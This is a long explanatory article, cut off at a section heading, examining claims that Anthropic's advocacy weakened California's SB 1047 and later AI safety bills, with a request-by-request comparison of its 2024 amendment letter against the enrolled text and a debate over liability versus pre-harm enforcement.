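# The Criticism That Anthropic's Advocacy Weakened Stronger AI Bills

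## The bills, the company and the two accusations

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, calls itself an AI safety and research company. Since 2023 it has warned lawmakers that future models could help people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks. It also asks for laws. Anthropic (2024) wrote in a letter to a California legislator on 23 July that private firms lack adequate incentives to manage such risks. In June 2026 it published a policy framework that would let governments block dangerous releases, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

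Some AI safety advocates say that the company has acted very differently when legislators were considering a real bill. They accuse Anthropic of repeatedly weakening the strongest bills. The dispute began in 2024 over a California bill called SB 1047. It resumed in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Within days the company promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

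### What a company with a safety framework stands to gain or lose

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and guarding against them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company tests each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and must adopt stronger security and safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar plans, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies committed to publishing one. All of these promises were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its own at any time.

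A law that requires some framework, whatever its contents, adds very little work for Anthropic, which already has one, and makes rivals without one do the same work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to saying so in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that some companies still had no such plan, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public about it. He expected companies like his own to be able to manage the bill's burden. When Anthropic endorsed the successor bill, SB 53, a year later, it noted that the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did.

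If a law requires a *good* framework, somebody outside the company decides what counts as good, and may fine the company or delay a release if the plan falls short. Anthropic had practical reasons to worry about this in 2024. Its leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and Anthropic admitted in the July letter that the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities".

Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated view of good policy both largely favor a law that requires a framework but lets the developer decide its contents. This makes it hard to infer the company's motives from its positions alone. The two don't align completely, since Anthropic also proposed that developers share liability after a disaster, which a company concerned only with its costs would probably have left out.

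### Four bills and a timeline

All four bills apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and expensive models. Each bill sets its own threshold, based on computing power, cost or revenue.

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The June 2024 version required developers to have a safety framework (which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", or SSP), be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits from 2028 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe such as mass casualties. Legislators softened the bill that August, but Newsom still vetoed it.

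Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, and frontier developers of any size to report serious incidents. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, described SB 53 as the "weaker sequel" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

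New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also deals with safety frameworks and incident reports. Vox described it as the second state bill aimed specifically at AI's catastrophic risks, coming between the two California bills. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives with cosponsors from both parties, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also preempt (override) state laws on frontier AI. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved eleven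 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2024 | An Assembly committee hears SB 1047, which the state Senate has already passed |
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic writes that it will support SB 1047 only with listed changes |
| Mid-August 2024 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes a softened SB 1047 |
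| 21 August 2024 | Amodei tells Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's expert working group reports; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release a discussion draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act |
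| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act |
| 16 October 2026 | Politico publishes Anthropic's own draft bill |

### The enforcement tools, from weakest to strongest

The dispute is almost entirely about what the state may do to a developer, and when. The order below is based roughly on how early and how directly the state can act on an unsafe model, and some of the placings are disputed.

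A transparency-only law is the weakest kind. It makes developers publish their plans, report incidents and tell the truth about both, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. SB 53 is such a law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it complies with the law. Amodei recognized this weakness in 2024, when Anthropic told Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

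After-harm liability comes next. It is a developer's legal duty to pay once its model has contributed to a disaster, which Anthropic called "deterrence". This rule is outcome-based because the law attaches consequences to the harm and lets the company choose its precautions. It ranks here because the state cannot act until people have been hurt, though anyone who thinks the prospect of a ruinous judgment changes behaviour years in advance would rank it higher.

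Liability needs a standard of care, which a court uses to decide whether the developer did enough. The usual one is reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 would have required more explicit proof of safety, a plan giving "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The strength of a standard depends on how the law enforces it. A standard that the state can enforce before a disaster is far more demanding than one that matters only in a lawsuit afterwards.

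In an audit, an independent evaluator checks a developer's models or its compliance. The June text would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The August amendments kept audits compulsory, but by Anthropic's reading, developers did not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

Anthropic's letters use the term "pre-harm enforcement" for the state's power to impose fines or seek injunctions over unsafe conduct before anyone has been hurt. The June text allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, so even for the smallest of them a first fine could have reached about $10 million. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is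 the stronger tool because a rich company can pay a fine and carry on. Under SB 1047 a court could have ordered a developer to shut a model down or even delete its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to the committee's analysis, the June text allowed those orders only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety.

A regulator is the strongest of these tools because it can strengthen most of the others without a new vote in the legislature. SB 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors, advise the state's Attorney General on violations and, from 2027, update the computing threshold for covered models, though it could not have lowered the $100 million floor. Anthropic objected that such a body would have wide latitude and might act on a political agenda. That latitude is also what makes a regulator powerful. A licence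 that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model would be stronger still, but SB 1047 never contained one, as the committee's staff pointed out.

### How a California bill changes, and what a veto does

A Senate bill (hence "SB") starts in California's Senate and then goes to the Assembly. In each house it goes through one or more policy committees and then, if it would cost the state money, the Appropriations Committee. Any of these committees can stop the bill, so its author will often accept changes to get their votes. Companies and campaign groups can also seek changes by sending a support-if-amended letter, which means they will back the bill only if legislators make the listed changes. If the Assembly passes an amended version, the Senate must vote again on the new text.

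Amendments can strengthen a bill as well as weaken it. SB 1047 passed the Senate 32–1 and reached the Assembly's privacy committee in June 2024. That committee's amendments strengthened the bill, partly by adding the audit requirement. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee made the large cuts in August, three weeks after its chair, Buffy Wicks, received Anthropic's letter.

Amendments don't list who asked for them, so tracing a cut to a company takes some inference. Here the inference has good support, since the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Wiener as saying that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. But Anthropic wasn't the only source of pressure. Trade associations opposed the bill, and members of Congress had written to Newsom against it on 15 August. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the "additional flexibility" in the amended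 text but still found substantial problems with it.

The amended bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side of the story. The governor then had to accept or reject the whole bill, because a California governor can strike individual spending items but not individual clauses of a policy bill. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, though they almost never do. In the 80-member Assembly, that takes 54 votes, five more than SB 1047 had received.

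Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it focused only on the largest models, and appointed a working group to advise on what should replace it. The bill's author had to start again with a new bill, SB 53, which was meant to put the group's recommendations into law.

### Direct dilution and lowered expectations

Critics often run two accusations together. They need different evidence.

Direct dilution is the claim that a particular bill lost specific powers because Anthropic asked for their removal. Much of this can be checked by comparing the company's letter with the bill's text before and after, to see which requests the legislature granted. It is still unclear whether the legislature would have made the same cuts without Anthropic, and whether the cuts improved the bill's chances.

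The accusation that Anthropic lowered expectations extends to bills it may never have edited. If a legislator proposes audits, or fines before harm occurs, opponents can answer that even the AI company best known for its safety concerns is content with disclosure. The next legislator may then start with disclosure and bargain down from there. Letters and redlined texts cannot show whether this happened. Useful evidence would include the first drafts of later bills and their sponsors' accounts of what influenced them. It would also have to separate Anthropic's influence from that of the 2024 veto, from which legislators drew a similar lesson.

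Anthropic and its defenders reply that a modest law that passes does more good than a strict one that the governor vetoes.

### The critics

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, attacked the July 2024 letter soon after Anthropic sent it. He called it a cynical procedural move, arguing that the proposed changes touched the subjects of many committees, each of which might get another chance to kill the bill. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, goes furthest, alleging that Anthropic both watered SB 1047 down and tried to kill it. Parts of his case rest on public letters that anyone can check and parts on people he does not name, so they deserve different degrees of trust.

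Other critics have also made compromises for years. Nathan Calvin helped shape SB 1047 as a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political arm and now works for Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group that sponsored both SB 1047 and the much milder SB 53. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill made him "viscerally angry", as Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, took the August 2024 amendments calmly. In *AI #78*, he told Anthropic, "You got most of what you wanted. Your move", and praised people who had softened their opposition in response. By October 2026 he had lost patience. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the company had offered Congress its draft as a "template or anchor", and wrote that Anthropic seemed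 roughly fine with a compromise he would now reject even on good terms.

Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, states the lowered-expectations charge most plainly. He argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation just when Congress might be ready for it. But he says the draft also has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, and that these improve on the FRONTIER Act.

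## What Anthropic asked to change in SB 1047 and what was changed

Anthropic sent its letter on 23 July 2024. The Assembly had last amended SB 1047 on 3 July, so that version is the right baseline for judging the company's influence. The Appropriations Committee adopted amendments on 15 August, and at the end of the month both houses passed the enrolled text, the final version that went to Newsom.

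### How the July text would have worked

The July version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), imposed most of its duties before training. A developer first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The most demanding of the SSP's ten required elements was that following it must give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". A critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting largely on its own, or anything comparably grave. The bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it did not mean full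 or practical certainty. The developer also had to specify in advance which tests and results would justify the assurance.

Before release, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause such a harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2028, the company would also need an outside audit every year. The June text had also required an auditor's certificate before release, but legislators removed that requirement on 3 July, so Anthropic's later letter could not have caused its removal.

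The certifications, incident reports and SSPs would have gone to the new Frontier Model Division. Besides advising the Attorney General, the division would have reviewed the certifications, published a summary of them and issued guidance on preventing catastrophic risks. The bill required developers to "consider" that guidance but did not explicitly require them to follow it.

The Attorney General could sue over a breach of any of these duties, even if nobody had been hurt. For violations from 2026 on, the Attorney General could also seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The same cap applied to a late incident report and to the release of a dangerous model. A court could order a model modified, shut down or deleted only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

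The bill imposed some duties on companies that trained no models. Cloud providers had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's work. Both cloud providers and developers had to publish uniform price schedules.

### What Anthropic proposed instead

Anthropic (2024) wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which required companies to have a safety and security protocol (SSP), be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It mainly objected to the state judging the protocol's contents. It argued that AI safety was so new that best practices were still a matter for original research, so the state might well enforce precautions that did not work. It also argued that the bill needed a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, only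 because someone had to write the standards the state would enforce, and that the division would have little else to do. The division would also have had a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models.

Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would have to write and publish an SSP but could decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty. If a weakness in a developer's SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

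Anthropic called that liability central to its proposal. It argued that a court wouldn't blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic said the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic added that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they didn't believe in and bear the consequences if they were wrong.

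The letter ended with a detailed list of six main changes and nine that Anthropic called minor. The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

### The fifteen requests

In the table, "adopted" means the enrolled text made substantially the change Anthropic had asked for. "Partly adopted" means it made some of the change but left out a significant part. The first six rows are the main requests.

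| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Enrolled text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for any violation; court orders only after harm or for imminent risk | Fines only after harm or for imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly adopted |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the SSP in judging reasonable care | Similar factors, but only in proposed jury instructions | Four factors written into the law | Adopted |
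| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | Division writes guidance, updates thresholds and advises the Attorney General | Division abolished; the agency writes guidance and audit rules and updates thresholds | Partly adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Required | Removed | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Required, with much lower fines | Refused |
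| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about the SSP and failures to follow it | Covers any breach of the developer's safety duties, and dangerous models even where no law is broken | Same coverage | Refused |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Specific tests and results named before training | Testing procedure before training; replicable test records before release | Partly adopted |
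| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required assessment | No exception for testing | Exception for "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement of compliance | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete the catch-all category | Catch-all included; no exclusion | Catch-all kept; no exclusion, but duties give way to conflicting federal contracts | Refused |
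| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the division | Filed with the division | Published with redactions and sent to the Attorney General | Adopted |
| Remove whistleblower duties involving contractors | Contractors must run their own reporting channels | Developer's channel serves contractors' staff; contractors still may not retaliate | Partly adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Threshold in computing operations only | The same threshold plus a $10 million minimum | Partly adopted |
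| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Courts may order deletion after harm or for imminent risk | Neither deletion nor secure storage mentioned | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

That makes five requests adopted, six partly adopted and four refused.

### Fines became harder to impose and injunctions easier

The change to civil penalties weakened the bill most. Writing for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained that developers would now face penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. He attributed this to stakeholders' concern about "premature enforcement".

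The legislature limited pre-harm enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. The company's letter would have let the state act, before any harm occurred, against a developer that had no SSP, kept it secret or ignored it. The enrolled bill (California Legislature, 2024) allowed fines for those failures only if they led to injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

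By contrast, the amendments loosened the bill's limits on injunctions. The July text had allowed them only for a model that had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. The enrolled text listed injunctive relief among the things the Attorney General could seek for a violation. Calvin called this a simplification that brought the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He described that bar as high but reachable. The enrolled text no longer named shutdown and deletion as possible orders, but it did not forbid them, and it still let courts grant any other relief they thought appropriate.

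If a developer had trained a covered model without ever writing a safety and security protocol (SSP), the state could have fined it millions of dollars under the July text. But the state couldn't have got a court order requiring the developer to write an SSP unless the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. Under the enrolled text, without harm or imminent risk, the state couldn't have fined the developer but could have asked a judge to order it to write the SSP.

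In Anthropic's (2024) letter to Newsom of 21 August, Amodei complained that the Attorney General "retains broad authority" to enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm. He called this a "vector for overreach", though a narrower one than the enforcement powers in the earlier bill. "Retains" is misleading, because the power to seek an injunction for a model that posed no imminent danger was new in August. This clause, which Anthropic opposed and failed to remove, is evidence against the claim that Anthropic stripped out all enforcement before harm.

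Under the amended bill, a violation that injured one person or damaged property would have been enough for a fine, but Anthropic's liability clause applied only to a catastrophic event, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Press reports at the time were unclear about the remaining limits on fines. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could now sue after a catastrophic event, or ask a company to stop an operation found to be dangerous.

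### The division's duties moved and the audit rules grew stronger

The committee removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, as Anthropic had asked, but gave what Calvin considered its three most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The amended bill kept the Board of Frontier Models, which was to have supervised the division, and expanded it from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and AI safety. The board would have to approve the agency's rules and guidance.

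Nobody took over the division's work of reviewing every developer's compliance statement, publishing a summary and advising the Attorney General on likely violations. The statements would go straight to the Attorney General, whose staff would have to spot the problems themselves. The law depended on that one office to bring lawsuits, so this was a real loss of enforcement capacity.

Anthropic had also wanted the agency to be able only to raise the threshold, so that the law would apply to fewer models over time. The enrolled text required the agency to "update" the threshold, which let it raise or lower the number of computing operations. The agency could not change the $100 million minimum cost. Developers still had to consider the state's guidance, a requirement that Anthropic had criticised in July. Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that this guidance was not mandatory.

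Audit requirements became stricter. The enrolled text required the agency to write binding regulations for auditors, instead of having the division issue guidance as in the July text. It also allowed the Attorney General to seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation. The first audits were moved up from 2028 to 2026, a year before the deadline for the new regulations.

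Anthropic's July letter had not mentioned audits, but its proposed limits on enforcement would have left the state unable, before harm occurred, to punish a developer for skipping one. By August the company was worried about the new arrangement, in which auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, under rules written by the state. Amodei thought this would probably not bring back the prescriptive enforcement he had opposed, but he found the wording ambiguous enough to raise concerns.

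The public would also have seen much more. Under the July text, developers filed their SSPs and audit reports with the division, while the enrolled text required them to publish both. They could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information, and the Attorney General could demand the full versions. Anthropic had asked for the publication of redacted SSPs, a change that made the bill stronger, but not for the publication of audit reports.

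A less noticed amendment narrowed one of the bill's exceptions. The July text did not count a harm as critical if the model had supplied information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. The August text limited this exception to information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Each paper is public, but an ordinary person could not have combined them, so the harm would count as critical.

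### Customer checks, whistleblowers and other half-measures

Anthropic had asked legislators to delete Section 22604, the rule on customer checks, because it duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' safety. The enrolled text kept the section, with duties nearly word for word the same as in July. Legislators did reduce the penalties by adding a separate scale of fines for cloud providers, capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. This was a large concession to cloud companies, but not the deletion Anthropic had requested. Legislators did remove Section 22605, on pricing.

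The whistleblower rules changed only slightly. Anthropic wanted protection only for employees who reported false statements about an SSP or a failure to follow it. The enrolled text still protected employees who reported that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. Anthropic got more of what it wanted on contractors. It had objected that the July text might require data labellers and even food vendors to set up reporting systems. The enrolled text required this only of developers, who had to open their own systems to contractors' staff working on covered models. In his August letter, Amodei listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections" among the issues that legislators had not addressed, which overlooks this change.

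Anthropic said it could not describe every test exactly before a training run began, since a run can last several months. Legislators accepted this point and required developers to set out their testing procedure before training but let them record the specific tests later, before release. Legislators kept the requirement that these records be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the procedure, which Anthropic had wanted to relax.

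Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model heavily enough has in effect made a new one, and the bill gave it all the duties of a developer. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Anthropic's formula would have set the same threshold for a model that cost $100 million, but for a model that cost $1 billion, it would have raised the threshold to $100 million and exempted many more companies.

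### Which changes other opponents also wanted

Several of the August amendments had backers besides Anthropic. In April 2024, more than three months before Anthropic's letter, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, criticized the Frontier Model Division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and the bill's penalties, including possible criminal liability. Silicon Republic reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator sent a letter in June, signed by more than 100 start-ups, warning that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Calvin attributed the removal of the pricing rules to complaints from start-ups as well as larger companies, and the $10 million exemption to a wish to protect open-source AI.

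The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that Wiener had also promised to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower provisions. Legislators rewrote both on 3 July, so he may have kept that promise before Anthropic wrote its letter. The July rewrite still allowed fines when no harm had occurred.

The limit on fines can most plausibly be traced to Anthropic. The company's letter centred on it, the amendment followed three weeks later, and Silicon Republic described it as Anthropic's suggestion. The perjury provision and the proposed division had enough opponents that either might have been removed anyway. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments did not reflect "100%" of what Anthropic wanted but addressed the core concerns of Anthropic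 "and many others in the industry".

Many others in the industry disagreed. In a letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition conceded that the amendments had touched on perjury and the timing of training but said they left the vast majority of its core concerns unaddressed. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who also opposed the bill, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they would appease a couple of leading AI companies without helping universities or open-source developers.

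### Halfway, or nearly everything?

Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill looked "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Samin, the campaigner who accuses Anthropic of trying to kill SB 1047, says the company got most of what it wanted. He counts five requests fully met, three partly met and one refused, which was for a longer deadline to report incidents.

By a simple count, Amodei is closer. If a partly adopted request counts as half, Anthropic got eight of its fifteen requests overall and three of its six main ones. One could reasonably change the table's verdicts on the division, the fine-tuning threshold and the deletion of weights to fully adopted, since what Anthropic objected to went away in each case. That would raise the total to nine and a half out of fifteen, or about 63 percent. Samin's own figures come to six and a half out of nine, or 72 percent.

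Samin's total of nine must leave out or merge several of the letter's fifteen requests. His count of only one refusal is a larger problem, because the enrolled text kept the customer checks, the broad whistleblower protections and the catch-all category of critical harm. Amodei's letter, which discussed the text of 19 August, had already listed the customer checks and the reporting deadline as unaddressed. The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, but neither provision had changed in Anthropic's favour when the bill passed.

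Still, a count gives the word "perjury" the same weight as the power to fine a company before a disaster. Anthropic made clear in its letter that its most important requests were narrower pre-harm enforcement, no new division, and liability tied to the SSP. Legislators granted the last of these and much of the other two. The requests they refused were mostly secondary. Anthropic had listed the reporting deadline among its minor changes, and cloud companies would have had to do the customer checks. Samin's broader claim that the company got most of what it cared about is better supported than his arithmetic. The main evidence against that claim is the new power to seek injunctions, along with the stricter audits.

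Anthropic failed to change SB 1047's deadline for reporting safety incidents in 2024. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed the next year, set a different deadline, giving developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

### What happened to liability

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, summarised Anthropic's changes in August 2024 as "including loosening legal liability", and others have since repeated versions of that description. It conflates two senses of liability. In the loose sense that the state can sue a company, the August amendments clearly reduced a company's liability, because the state could now seek most fines only after harm had occurred. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* more exactly described the amendments as focusing liability on events after they had happened.

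The August amendments left liability after harm largely intact. The Attorney General could still recover damages, including punitive damages, and the fines kept their ceilings of 10 and 30 percent. A developer still couldn't use a contract to shift its liability to customers, and a court could still hold its affiliates responsible if it had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. The bill did not affect victims' rights under other laws.

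Anthropic had asked for this kind of liability to be kept and made clearer. The July text had only told the division to propose jury instructions about the quality of a developer's SSP, and the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore them. The enrolled text wrote into the law itself the factors a court would consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: how good its SSP was, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The quality of a developer's SSP would help or hurt its defense, but none of these factors was conclusive.

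This put Anthropic at odds with much of the industry. Y Combinator had argued in its letter that responsibility for misuse belonged "with those who abuse these tools", whereas Anthropic thought developers should share it. After the amendments, a coalition still complained of "untenable liability risks" in a letter published by CCIA, which suggests that other companies did not think the changes had gutted liability for disasters.

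The charge of dilution has some force on the standard of care. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. This shifted the test from the evidence that a model was safe to the developer's conduct, so a company that took every sensible precaution but still could not show that its model was safe might have failed the old test and passed the new one. Anthropic never listed this substitution among its requests, but it had criticised the old standard and used the new one in its own liability clause. The change also made the developer's position easier after a disaster, since the same standard would decide whether it had broken the law. It is hard to say how much easier, because the July text had already disclaimed any need for certainty and no court ever applied either version.

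## Whether liability after a disaster can replace enforcement before it

How much SB 1047 lost in August 2024 depends on how well the threat of liability works. If a developer that expects to pay for a disaster takes the same precautions as one that expects a fine for skipping them, California lost little by giving up most early fines. Anthropic thought liability would work better than early enforcement, while its critics thought liability would hardly work at all against the worst disasters, which were the bill's main concern.

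### Anthropic's case for deterrence

The argument's premise is that AI safety is too new a science for anyone to know which precautions work best. Anthropic warned that overly prescriptive rules might lock the industry into poor practices for a long time.

On this view, developers know more than an agency would because they train and test the models and see the failures first. A company that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to use that knowledge to make one less likely, including by taking precautions that no regulator has thought of. It can also change its methods as soon as it learns something, without waiting for an agency to rewrite a rule.

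The published safety framework was meant to make the threat of liability concrete. After a catastrophe, a court would compare the company's plan with "best practices or relevant standards". Each plan would be a public record of what the company thought reasonable care required. A company whose rivals had all published stricter plans would have trouble defending its own. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies revised their plans.

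Some legal scholars also favor putting liability first. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to three writers who wanted tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil argued that developers impose risks on outsiders without paying for them, and that liability corrects this directly. He thought regulators could make companies adopt well-established safety practices but were badly placed to make them look for new ones. He stressed that the expectation of liability changes a company's decisions more than any actual award does, so liability can influence those decisions before harm occurs.

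But Weil wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Anthropic proposed reasonable care. Weil thinks that standard would only require developers to follow established practice, giving them little reason to look for anything better. In *liability for accidents* (2008), Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, writes that negligence rules are bad at controlling behavior that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. Anthropic defended deterrence largely as a way to encourage experimentation, yet the standard it proposed encourages experimentation less than strict liability would.

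If nobody yet knew the best practices, a court, like a regulator, would have had little to measure a plan against. Anthropic answered that best practices would emerge, but that only helps with disasters that happen after they do. Weil points out that a court does have one advantage over a regulator, because by the time it rules, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and the failure is evidence about how risky the system was.

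### Clinical trials, reckless driving and bad test plans

Tegmark told Vox that barring enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The FDA, the US drug regulator, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown in trials that it is safe and effective. Few people would accept a system in which drug companies could skip the trials and compensate families after patients died.

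The comparison with drug regulation fits the critics' principle, but it makes the bill sound stricter than it was. No version of SB 1047 let the state approve a model before release. The July text required developers to do their own tests and draw their own conclusions, and the state could sue if they did so badly. Drug regulators can also rely on trial methods that scientists have refined over decades, and Anthropic's main argument was that AI has nothing comparable.

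Samin's comparison with reckless driving meets that objection better. He points out that the law punishes reckless drivers even if they hit nobody, and that courts can order people to stop dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. Reckless driving is also a loose standard, which courts apply case by case without a list of approved manoeuvres. So a state can act before harm without prescribing exactly what people must do. But police and judges can recognise dangerous driving because they have seen a great deal of driving. Samin also overstates Anthropic's position when he writes that it opposed any form of pre-harm enforcement, since its letter kept a few narrow grounds for it.

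A more detailed critique appeared on an AI safety forum in July 2024, soon after the letter became public. Its author went through Anthropic's requests one at a time and concentrated on the Attorney General's power to sue a company over a grossly inadequate testing plan. The author wrote that removing this power would eliminate the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes proactively, and that some harms are difficult to remedy afterwards. The author also wrote that Anthropic's changes were not what one would expect from a company with a major concern about existential risk, such as human extinction, but did not find this surprising, since SB 1047 itself seemed confused on the point. Early lawsuits, reproducible test plans and broad whistleblower protection all have drawbacks, the author argued, but these are easier to justify if the goal is to prevent an irrecoverable disaster.

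The same author was much less sure that the bill would have worked. The author called it "extremely unclear" whether the state would have caught bad testing plans, and thought this might have depended on who staffed the Frontier Model Division. Courts judging a plan after a disaster would be less open to industry capture than an agency, but their judges would not be technical experts. The author was unsure whether the July bill would do more good than harm, and expected Anthropic's changes to make its effect smaller, whether good or bad.

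### When the harm is bigger than the company

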